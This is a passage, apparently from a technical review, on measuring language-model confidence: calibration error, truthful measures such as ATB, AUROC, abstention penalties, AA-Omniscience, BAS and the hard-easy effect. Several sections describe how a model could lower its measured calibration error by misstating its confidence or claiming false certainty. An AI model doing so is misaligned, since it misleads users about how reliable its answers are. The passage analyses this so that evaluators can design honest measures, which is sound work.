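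The skill score corrects for the direct effect of accuracy on the baseline, but difficulty can still affect it in other ways. If the model has about the same chance of success on every question in a set, its skill is near zero even when it reports that chance exactly. The evaluator also computes the base rate from the answers being scored, which makes the skill score slightly improper in small samples. Near 100% accuracy, the baseline is so small that a few errors can change the skill score greatly.

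### Calibration measures that reward honesty

A calibrated model's Brier score doesn't approach zero as the test grows, and on questions with a 50% chance of success it stays near 0.25. ECE with suitable bins does approach zero, but a model can lower it by reporting probabilities other than its best estimates. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024), Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues asked whether one measure could avoid both problems. They call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true chances gets the best expected score by stating them.

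Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show how much a model can lower its measured calibration error by hiding its true chances of being correct. Suppose those chances lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that states them exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3 if each distinct value has its own bin, while a model that always states 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 answers. Grouping nearby values into shared bins narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Hartline, Hu and Wu also prove that replacing every confidence with the average confidence never raises the error on any of the earlier measures they consider, whatever the outcomes.

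Their solution, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the answers into those below it and the rest.
2. In each group, add up confidence minus outcome over the answers, and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n², where n is the total number of answers.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

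In the 100-answer example, confidence minus outcome adds up to 0, 1.5 and 7.5 at the three levels. A random cut-off has a 20% chance of falling between 0.75 and 0.95, which gives 1.5² + 7.5² = 58.5. Any other cut-off gives 9² = 81. The average is therefore 76.5, and dividing by 100² gives an ATB of 0.0077. A calibrated model with the same confidences would have an average ATB of 0.0013.

ATB is truthful because the variance of a sum of independent outcomes is the sum of their variances. An honest model's expected score is Σ q(1 − q) / n² wherever the cut-off falls, and misstating probabilities can only raise it. Ordinary squared calibration error divides by the size of each bin, so a model can lower its expected error by merging its answers into fewer bins. The proof fails if outcomes are dependent, as they may be when several questions concern the same passage.

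ATB is truthful, so it doesn't reward a model for hiding information, but it can't replace the Brier score because it gives almost no reward for revealing information. Suppose the example model's true accuracies are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. On 100 new questions drawn at random, stating these accuracies would give an average ATB of 0.00193, while always stating 0.72 would give 0.00202. These values are the Brier scores, 0.1925 and 0.2016, divided by 100. Stating the true accuracies gives the better score, but the difference is much smaller than the score's chance variation.

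Language models raise a further difficulty because they choose which answer to give. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu et al., 2025) shows that a measure that is truthful for fixed events can stop being truthful when applied to a model's confidence in its chosen answer. If q is the probability that the answer is right, the variance q(1 − q) is smaller for a very unlikely answer than for one with an even chance, so giving a worse answer can improve the score. The paper corrects this by adding the error rate divided by n. An honest answer then contributes an amount proportional to 1 − q², which is lowest for the most likely answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* combines correctness and squared error in its reward in the same way.

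Lu and colleagues also tested whether truthful measures give more stable rankings. They compared versions of one image classifier using 5 bins and 2,000 bins. Changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration and predictive quality under the usual calibration error, but not under the truthful measures. This is evidence against relying on a single ECE ranking, though the test didn't include language models.

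Exact truthfulness is harder to achieve if a forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose it expects some coin flips, followed by events that are certain to happen or certain not to. If too many flips come up heads, it can state 0.5 for some of the events it knows won't happen, to make its record at 0.5 look perfect. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts can remove every incentive of this kind. It also constructs measures for which the possible gain from dishonesty shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. The impossibility result applies to an agent that sees the result of each attempt before stating its confidence in the next, but not to an ordinary benchmark, where the model receives no feedback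 between questions.

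## Ranking answers and deciding when to abstain

Confidence scores can be useful even if they are inaccurate, as long as right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. Cacioli illustrates this with two hypothetical models. Model A gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right only 80% of the time, but it gives 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

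| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Error rate among its most confident answers | 10% | 0% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Model B is overconfident by 0.08, but its discrimination is perfect. A user who accepts only the answers it gives with 95% confidence gets 80 right answers per 100 questions and no wrong ones.

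### AUROC

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

Perfect discrimination gives 1 and random confidence gives 0.5, so model B scores 1 and model A scores 0.5.

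The 100-answer example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 909 pairs, the two tie in 688, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 419. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (909 + 344) / 2,016 = 0.62. Its standard error is about 0.06, so 100 answers are barely enough to show that this model's confidence is better than random.

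The name comes from a curve that plots the share of right answers a user accepts against the share of wrong ones, as the user lowers the cut-off for accepting answers. At a cut-off of 0.95, the user accepts 56% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. At 0.75, the shares are 85% and 68%, and at 0.55 both are 100%. Joining these points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives a curve with an area of 0.62 beneath it.

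AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so applying a strictly increasing function to them, which preserves both order and ties, leaves it unchanged. Recalibrating the example's confidences from 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.62. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a model that gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Its AUROC would be 1 despite its extreme overconfidence.

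The recalibration function has to be strictly increasing to guarantee that the AUROC stays the same. A function that maps different confidence levels to the same value, as isotonic regression often does, creates ties. If recalibration gave the two lower groups in the example the same confidence of 0.64, which is their combined accuracy, the ECE would still be 0 but the AUROC would fall to 0.60.

### Risk-coverage curves

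In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers given (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage). In the 100-answer example, the three confidence levels give three points on the curve.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
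| 0.95 | 50% | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 19 of 80 | 24% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 28 of 100 | 28% |

Answering only half the questions lowers the error rate by eight percentage points. A user who needs an error rate of 10% can't get it from this model at any cut-off, and no strictly increasing recalibration would change that.

The area under this curve (AURC) averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The AURC here is about 0.22 with ties broken at random. A random order would give 0.28, and an order that put every right answer first would give 0.04.

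Ties in confidence also limit which coverage levels a user can choose. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full confidence to 68.4% of its answers, so a user who wants lower coverage has to pick among answers with the same confidence.

The most accurate model at full coverage may not be the most accurate at lower coverage. On Cacioli's trivia questions, Gemma 2 got 62.7% of all answers right and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 got 58.4%. On the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, Llama 3 got 82.8% right and Gemma 2 got 80.1%. Someone who plans to discard doubtful answers should therefore compare models at the coverage they expect to use.

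### A benchmark of confidence estimators

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, compared confidence estimators on discrimination and calibration. Their benchmark, RMCB, contains 347,496 reasoning traces from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained most of the methods on traces from ten datasets and tested them on six others, which cover mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. They left out answer consistency because generating many long traces per question takes too much computation.

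| Method | Input | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the whole trace | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The same text, plus its division into steps | 0.670 | 0.148 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | The model's internal activations at each step | 0.653 | 0.150 |
| Verbalized confidence | The model's own statement | 0.603 | 0.279 |

Across the ten methods in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' main comparison, those with a higher AUROC mostly had a lower ECE too. They conclude that there is a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, since different methods have the best AUROC and the best ECE, but their averages don't support this well. ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best, much less than the standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 in each method's AUROC across the six models.

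They did find a trade-off during tuning, where choosing settings by AUROC alone often produced very poor calibration. This is expected, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. They therefore tuned every method on a weighted sum, 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE).

The low AUROCs are a bigger concern than the gap between the top two methods. Even with the best method, a wrong answer outranks a right one about a third of the time, and no strictly increasing recalibration can change that. More elaborate ways of processing the activations did no better than simple ones, and the researchers suspect that the activations they used don't contain enough information.

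### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

A model that is better at a task usually has more evidence to base its confidence on, so its AUROC may be higher even if it uses that evidence no better. Psychologists deal with this problem using signal detection theory, which describes tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each review produces an amount of internal evidence, and that the evidence follows one normal distribution for positive reviews and another for negative ones. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The distance between their means, called d′, measures how well the judge can tell them apart:

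d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The hit rate is the share of positive reviews judged positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews judged positive. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a d′ of about 2.

Two ideal judges can have different AUROCs even though both base their confidence on all the evidence they have, favour neither response and could not use the evidence any better. A judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66, while a judge with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80.

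Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the available evidence, and both ideal judges score 1.

Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three two-choice tasks, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC closely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks even though the M-ratio did not differ significantly. Mistral judging whether sentences were spoken or written had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek judging sentiment, but a lower AUROC.

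This method doesn't fit open-ended questions such as "What is absinthe?", which have no pair of responses from which to calculate d′. Some researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives. Cacioli explains that this fails because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 however informative the confidence is. The remaining variation in the ratio closely followed the relative spread of confidence in wrong and right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

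An earlier paper, Cacioli's *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), used the M-ratio in this way and shows how unstable it can be. One Llama 3 model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with its weights compressed and once at 16-bit precision. The M-ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four domains, to 1.54, the highest. The two rankings of domains by M-ratio were uncorrelated, while AUROC ranked the domains identically both times. The M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, and the d′ values were all below 0.9. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies small changes.

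### Metacognitive information

Cacioli's replacement, which builds on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, needs no pair of responses:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence, and I(correct; confidence) is the average amount by which seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The normalized information is I(correct; confidence) divided by H(correct). It is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when confidence identifies every wrong answer. If each confidence level is its own group, I(correct; confidence) is the resolution part of the logarithmic score and H(correct) is the uncertainty part. In the 100-answer example, I(correct; confidence) is 0.022 and H(correct) is 0.593, so the normalized information is 0.037.

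Chance inflates this value in small samples. Randomly shuffling the example's confidences among its answers would give about 0.017 on average, and subtracting that leaves 0.02. Cacioli makes the same correction and reports values on trivia from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama 3.

The measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions, so there is little evidence yet that it changes conclusions. It corrects for the share of correct answers but not for d′, so the two ideal judges would still get different scores. It also ignores direction, so a model that was consistently less confident when right would score well even though its AUROC would be below 0.5.

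### Penalties for wrong answers

AUROC and AURC summarize many possible cut-offs, but a person using a model has to choose one. The choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

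This is positive only if q is greater than t, so t is the right cut-off under this penalty. With t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the same answer scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points on average.

The next table applies three thresholds, t, to the 100-answer example. The model answers only when its stated confidence is above t. The expected score assumes that the stated confidence is accurate.

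| t | Penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Expected score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 72 | 28 | 0 | 62 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 25 | −50 |

At t = 0.9, the model would have done better by not answering at all. Recalibration would fix this by lowering the confidence of its most confident answers to 0.80, so it would abstain. At t = 0.5, recalibration would not change the score, because all three confidence levels would stay above the threshold.

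### Stating the threshold in the question

Ordinary accuracy scoring corresponds to t = 0. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. The paper argues that this trains models to guess when they are unsure, and that a few separate hallucination tests can't offset this effect.

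Its proposal is to add the scoring rule to the instructions of the main benchmarks: answer only if you are more than t confident, since a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The paper suggests thresholds such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (It lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.)

Stating the threshold t gives a model a basis for deciding how cautious to be. If the penalty is hidden, a bold model and a cautious one may differ only in their assumptions about the scoring. Once t is stated, the best policy is to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t, whatever its value. The paper calls this "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can test it by repeating the questions with different thresholds and checking how often the model answers and errs, even if the model never outputs a confidence.

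It is less clear whether models can follow such instructions precisely. Servajean and Servajean told models that one of two responses carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give that response in all three tasks, and the other two models did so in most cases. This suggests that models adjust in the right direction, but the prompts included no numerical threshold or option to abstain.

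### How AA-Omniscience scores answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a factual benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

Partly correct answers and abstentions score 0, and wrong answers lose 1 point, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but they don't give this threshold. A model that is 60% sure might reasonably abstain and score lower on average than if it had answered.

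At launch, only three of 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that always abstained would have scored 0 and ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

They also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong. Replacing one abstention with a wrong answer also raises the rate more for better models. The increase is 1.25 percentage points if the model got 20 of 100 questions right, but 5 points if it got 80 right.

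This matters because some rankings now use the hallucination rate directly. The October 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the company's own benchmark, and 5% to non-hallucination (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same update removed benchmark questions that had become too easy. Most models now score lower on AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis warns that the drop comes from the new question set, not from changes in the models.

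Another ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), the Decision Index, uses a score that takes account of confidence. Right answers score between 50 and 100, wrong ones between 0 and 50, and the stated confidence, s, moves the score within each half. Whether such a score rewards honesty depends on the formula. If a right answer scored 50 + 50s and a wrong one 50 − 50s, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming certainty. Scores of 100 − 50(1 − s)² and 50 − 50s² would make honesty optimal, because they are a rescaled version of the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

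### BAS: averaging over thresholds

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid choosing one threshold by averaging over all of them. Their Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that the model answers whenever its confidence s is at least t, uses the penalty t/(1 − t), and gives every t from 0 to 1 equal weight. The average score for one answer is then

s if it is correct, and s + ln(1 − s) if it is wrong.

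Higher scores are better, and always abstaining gives a score of 0. If the stated confidence is s and the true chance of being right is q, the expected score is s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s). Its slope, 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − s), is zero only at s = q, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

The 100-answer example has a BAS of 0.31. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.72 would raise it to 0.36, and recalibrating each confidence level would raise it to 0.38. The Brier and logarithmic scores rank these three sets of confidences in the same order.

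Like those scores, BAS is a weighted sum of penalties over thresholds. On the same scale, its weight at threshold t is 1/(1 − t). This weight is 100 at t = 0.99, nearly the same as the logarithmic score's, but only about 1 at t = 0.01, where the logarithmic score's weight is 101. BAS therefore penalizes a model severely for false certainty but only mildly for needless uncertainty.

All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested had a positive BAS on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and a negative BAS on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97 versus −1.26). More of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

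Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and using the most probable one, raised its BAS to −0.25. Isotonic regression raised it to 0.02, which removes the harm but leaves little benefit. Llama was right on about 19% of the questions, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.19 would also score 0.02.

The severe penalty is also the main weakness of BAS. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to AI agents, notes that a single near-certain error can dominate the result. As with the logarithmic score, the result therefore depends heavily on the maximum confidence allowed. Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 0.9999, and a wrong answer at that cap scores −8.2. With a cap of 0.99, it would score −3.6.

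Besides weighting all thresholds equally, Wu and colleagues tried weights that favour high thresholds, as a hospital might. Under the strictest weighting, GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.1 to −13.6, but the ranking of the three models they compared did not change on any of the three tests.

### EURO: comparing with a perfect checker

Subramani and colleagues propose a measure called EURO (expected utility renormalized by the oracle). It compares ways of assigning confidence to the same set of answers. At threshold t, each right answer that the user trusts earns 1 − t, and each wrong answer that the user rejects earns t. EURO divides the total by what a perfect checker would earn:

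EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × right answers trusted + t × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − t) × all right answers + t × all wrong answers]

At t = 0.75, a user of the 100-answer model trusts the 50 answers at 0.95, of which 40 are right, and rejects the other 50, of which 18 are wrong. The score is (10 + 13.5) / (18 + 21) = 0.60. At t = 0.9, the same choices score 0.62, but rejecting every answer would score 0.78.

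Averaging EURO over all thresholds gives AUC-EURO. A perfect checker scores 1, but one that always reports 0.5 confidence for a model that is right half the time still scores 0.75, so a score that looks high may come from a checker that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A skill score that gives this constant forecast 0 would be easier to interpret.

When the average score is split by risk threshold, the models' raw token probabilities scored 0.90 on MMLU exam questions for thresholds below 1/3 but only 0.54 for those above 2/3. A classifier trained on the models' late-layer activations scored 0.91 and 0.80 in the same ranges. Nearly all of its advantage was therefore at the medium and high thresholds, where trusting a wrong answer is penalized more heavily.

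### One penalty for every domain

A wrong trivia answer usually does less harm than a wrong drug dose, so a benchmark that applies the same penalty across domains doesn't reflect the harm errors cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect this harm, which depends on the problem, the application and the users, but describes such tailoring as impractical. It recommends openly stated thresholds instead, even if they are somewhat arbitrary. This makes the test fair to the models, although the total score won't necessarily be meaningful to a particular user.

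The penalty for wrong answers can also affect which model ranks higher. Based on the rates that Jackson and colleagues report, Grok 4 got about 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and 39% wrong, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and 22% wrong. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 scores about 0 and Haiku about −6. With a penalty of 3, Haiku scores about −50 and Grok 4 about −78. The order changes at a penalty of about 1.3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.57. Both models might abstain more often if the instructions stated the higher penalty, so these scores describe only their existing answers.

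A single threshold also tests confidence only where the model's chances of success lie on both sides of it. Suppose a well-calibrated model has a 95% chance of answering each factual question correctly and a 30% chance of solving each mathematics problem. With a penalty of 1, it answers only the factual questions. It would get the same score if its confidence were 60% on the factual questions and 10% on the mathematics problems, so the test would miss a large calibration error in both domains.

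Averaging over thresholds catches such errors, but BAS and AUC-EURO still apply one set of weights to every domain unless the evaluator changes them. Evaluators can let readers choose the weights by publishing the number of right, wrong and declined answers in each domain at several stated thresholds. A hospital and a quiz website could then each apply the penalty for wrong answers that suits them.

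## How accuracy and difficulty distort comparisons

Two models can express confidence in exactly the same way and still get very different calibration scores, because one of them answers more questions correctly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, demonstrate this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. (They are a different team from the Yang and colleagues who distinguished response calibration from capability calibration.) If the model's accuracy is a, all its answers fall into one bin and

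ECE = |a − q|.

A share a of the answers have a squared error of (1 − q)² and the rest have q², so

Brier score = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q).

The table gives both scores for three models that always state 0.9.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a model gives every answer the same confidence, and that confidence is above 0.5, its Brier score improves steadily as accuracy rises. Its ECE improves only until accuracy reaches the stated confidence. Beyond that point the model is underconfident, and further gains in accuracy make its ECE worse.

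The confidence doesn't have to be constant for this to happen. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean μ₁, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean μ₀. If both are overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply mean confidence minus accuracy, which comes to

ECE = μ₀ − a(1 − μ₁ + μ₀).

If a model's mean confidence is 0.9 on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85 lowers its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.26 to 0.035. Yang and colleagues present this as a limiting case and don't claim that real models differ only in accuracy.

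### A flaw in the score or a real difference in risk?

There is a good case that nothing is wrong with these scores. Confidence of 0.9 is further from the actual accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time than of one that is right 85% of the time. A company that releases answers at 0.9 confidence expects 10 errors per 100 answers, but it will get 15 from the more accurate model and 40 from the less accurate one. Saying that the two models behave identically also overlooks that the weaker one did not lower its confidence to match its ability.

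The scores mislead readers who take them as evidence that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Both models have an AUROC of 0.5 because their confidence is always 0.90. A developer who raised accuracy from 0.60 to 0.85 without changing confidence could still report that ECE had fallen by five sixths, from 0.30 to 0.05. If the more accurate model then took a harder test and got 60% right with the same confidence, its ECE would also be 0.30.

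ECE correctly describes the risk of trusting a model's confidence on a particular set of questions, but it is poor evidence about why one model did better than another. It is therefore poor evidence for claims that larger models, or models that reason before answering, do better because they "know what they know".

### The hard-easy effect

A model that always states 0.9 is overconfident on every test where its accuracy is below 90% and underconfident on every test where it is above. This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect, which psychologists found in people. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes a 1977 study of two-option general-knowledge questions in which people were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier ones.

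One explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A harder test lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only as far as the forecaster notices the difficulty. Suppose mean confidence moves half as far as accuracy and the two are equal at 75%. A test with 55% accuracy then gets a mean confidence of 65%, and a test with 95% accuracy gets 85%. The forecaster is overconfident by 10 points on the hard test and underconfident by 10 on the easy one, even though it has no general tendency toward overconfidence.

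The confidence scale also contributes to the effect. With two options, the minimum confidence is 0.5, so mean confidence can't be lower than accuracy on a test with 50% accuracy, and it can't be higher than accuracy on a test with 100% accuracy. Random errors at either end of the scale can only move confidence towards the middle.

Chance variation in accuracy has a similar result, because an unlucky run of wrong answers makes both the test look harder and the forecaster look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions and found that the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared after they corrected for this variation and for the ends of the scale.

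Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives the exact condition. Let d be the accuracy on a test and f the mean confidence. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and overconfidence is

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)],

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. A hard-easy effect appears whenever the part in square brackets is negative. A forecaster whose confidence is unrelated to the questions always meets this condition, since the correlation is then zero. A forecaster who is perfectly calibrated on every question almost always meets it as well.

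Suppose a calibrated model takes many 20-question tests and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. Its accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. It appears overconfident by 0.10 on the tests where it gets 13 right, and underconfident by 0.10 on those where it gets 17 right. Sorting the tests by score therefore produces a hard-easy effect, even though all the tests were equally hard.

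Merkle concludes that we can't use the presence of the effect to tell good judges from bad ones, or one explanation from another. The size of the effect can still be informative. On tests of 2,000 questions, the standard deviation in this example would be only 0.01, so chance couldn't explain a difference of 20 points between a hard benchmark and an easy one.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

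Differences of that size occur in language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* describes a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, and six were chat models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Overall, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

The overall gap is nine points, but it differs greatly between the six sets of questions. The next table shows the average results of the 11 models on each set, with overconfidence calculated before rounding.

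| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging prewritten answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
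| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. More reading questions and fewer logic puzzles would have made the same models look less overconfident, and enough easy questions would have made them look underconfident.

A question that is hard for one model may be easy for another, which the averages do not show. On the logic puzzles, four models got at least 95% right, with mean confidence between 82% and nearly 100%. The other seven got 29% to 45% right, and all were overconfident by 26 to 55 percentage points. Comparing a strong model with a weak one on the same questions therefore also means comparing results on an easy test with results on a hard one, so the dependence of ECE on accuracy is closely related to the hard-easy effect.

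This doesn't always favour the stronger model. On the reading questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99% of the time with a mean confidence of 83%, while Llama 3.1 8B was right 84% of the time with a mean confidence of 86%. Claude's ECE was 0.17 and Llama's 0.12.

On HaluEval, every model judges the same prewritten answers, 52% of which are correct, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in calibration. OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 reported a mean confidence of 96% and had an ECE of 0.45. However, these results only show how models judge supplied text, and Claude Sonnet 4 was much better calibrated on some of the other benchmarks.

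### LifeEval

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at death and states its confidence that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A narrower range makes the question harder in a way the model can see.

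No real person's death decides whether the answer is right. The researchers calculate the probability of success from the US Social Security Administration's life tables, which list q_i, the chance that a person of a given sex who reaches age i dies at that age. If the person has reached age a, the model predicts age k and the range is r years, the probability of success is

p = Σ S_i × q_i, for i from k − r to k + r,

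where S_i is the chance of surviving from age a to age i. This is the product of (1 − q_j) over the ages from a to i − 1.

Suppose a person has reached 90 and has a 0.2 chance of dying at that age and at each later age they reach. A prediction that they will die at 91, give or take a year, is correct if they die at 90, 91 or 92. The probability of this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.488, so a calibrated model should state a confidence of about 49%.

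The life tables also give the highest probability of being correct that any prediction could achieve on each question, which averages 56.8% over the questions. Difficulty is one minus this maximum. Both accuracy and difficulty are calculated rather than estimated from a sample of answers, so chance variation in the answers can't create a hard-easy effect here.

The effect was nevertheless strong. With a range of one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability of success was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but by much less than their probability of success fell.

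The researchers then measured how much each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence barely changes.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence on difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
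| Correlation of confidence with probability of success | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The two groups were almost equally accurate, so the difference in ECE reflects a difference in confidence. The slopes of individual models ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 to nearly 1 for Claude Haiku 3, whose mean confidence was 80%.

The researchers favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal, which fits the lower correlation among chat models. But confidence that varies at random and confidence that hardly varies can both produce a slope near 1, so the slope alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

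A bigger concern is that the life tables are public, so some models may have memorized them. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, to check the written reasoning for signs of memorization. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses, including at least 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3.

The hard-easy effect persisted in the responses that showed no such evidence, but each of these three reasoning models gave only 35 to 45 of them. With only those responses included, the slope for o3 rose from 0.19 to 0.41. The clearest comparison is between Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a slope of 0.18, and Claude Haiku 3, with a slope of 0.99. Both almost never appeared to use the tables, so memorization doesn't account for the whole difference between reasoning and chat models.

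### MacroCE

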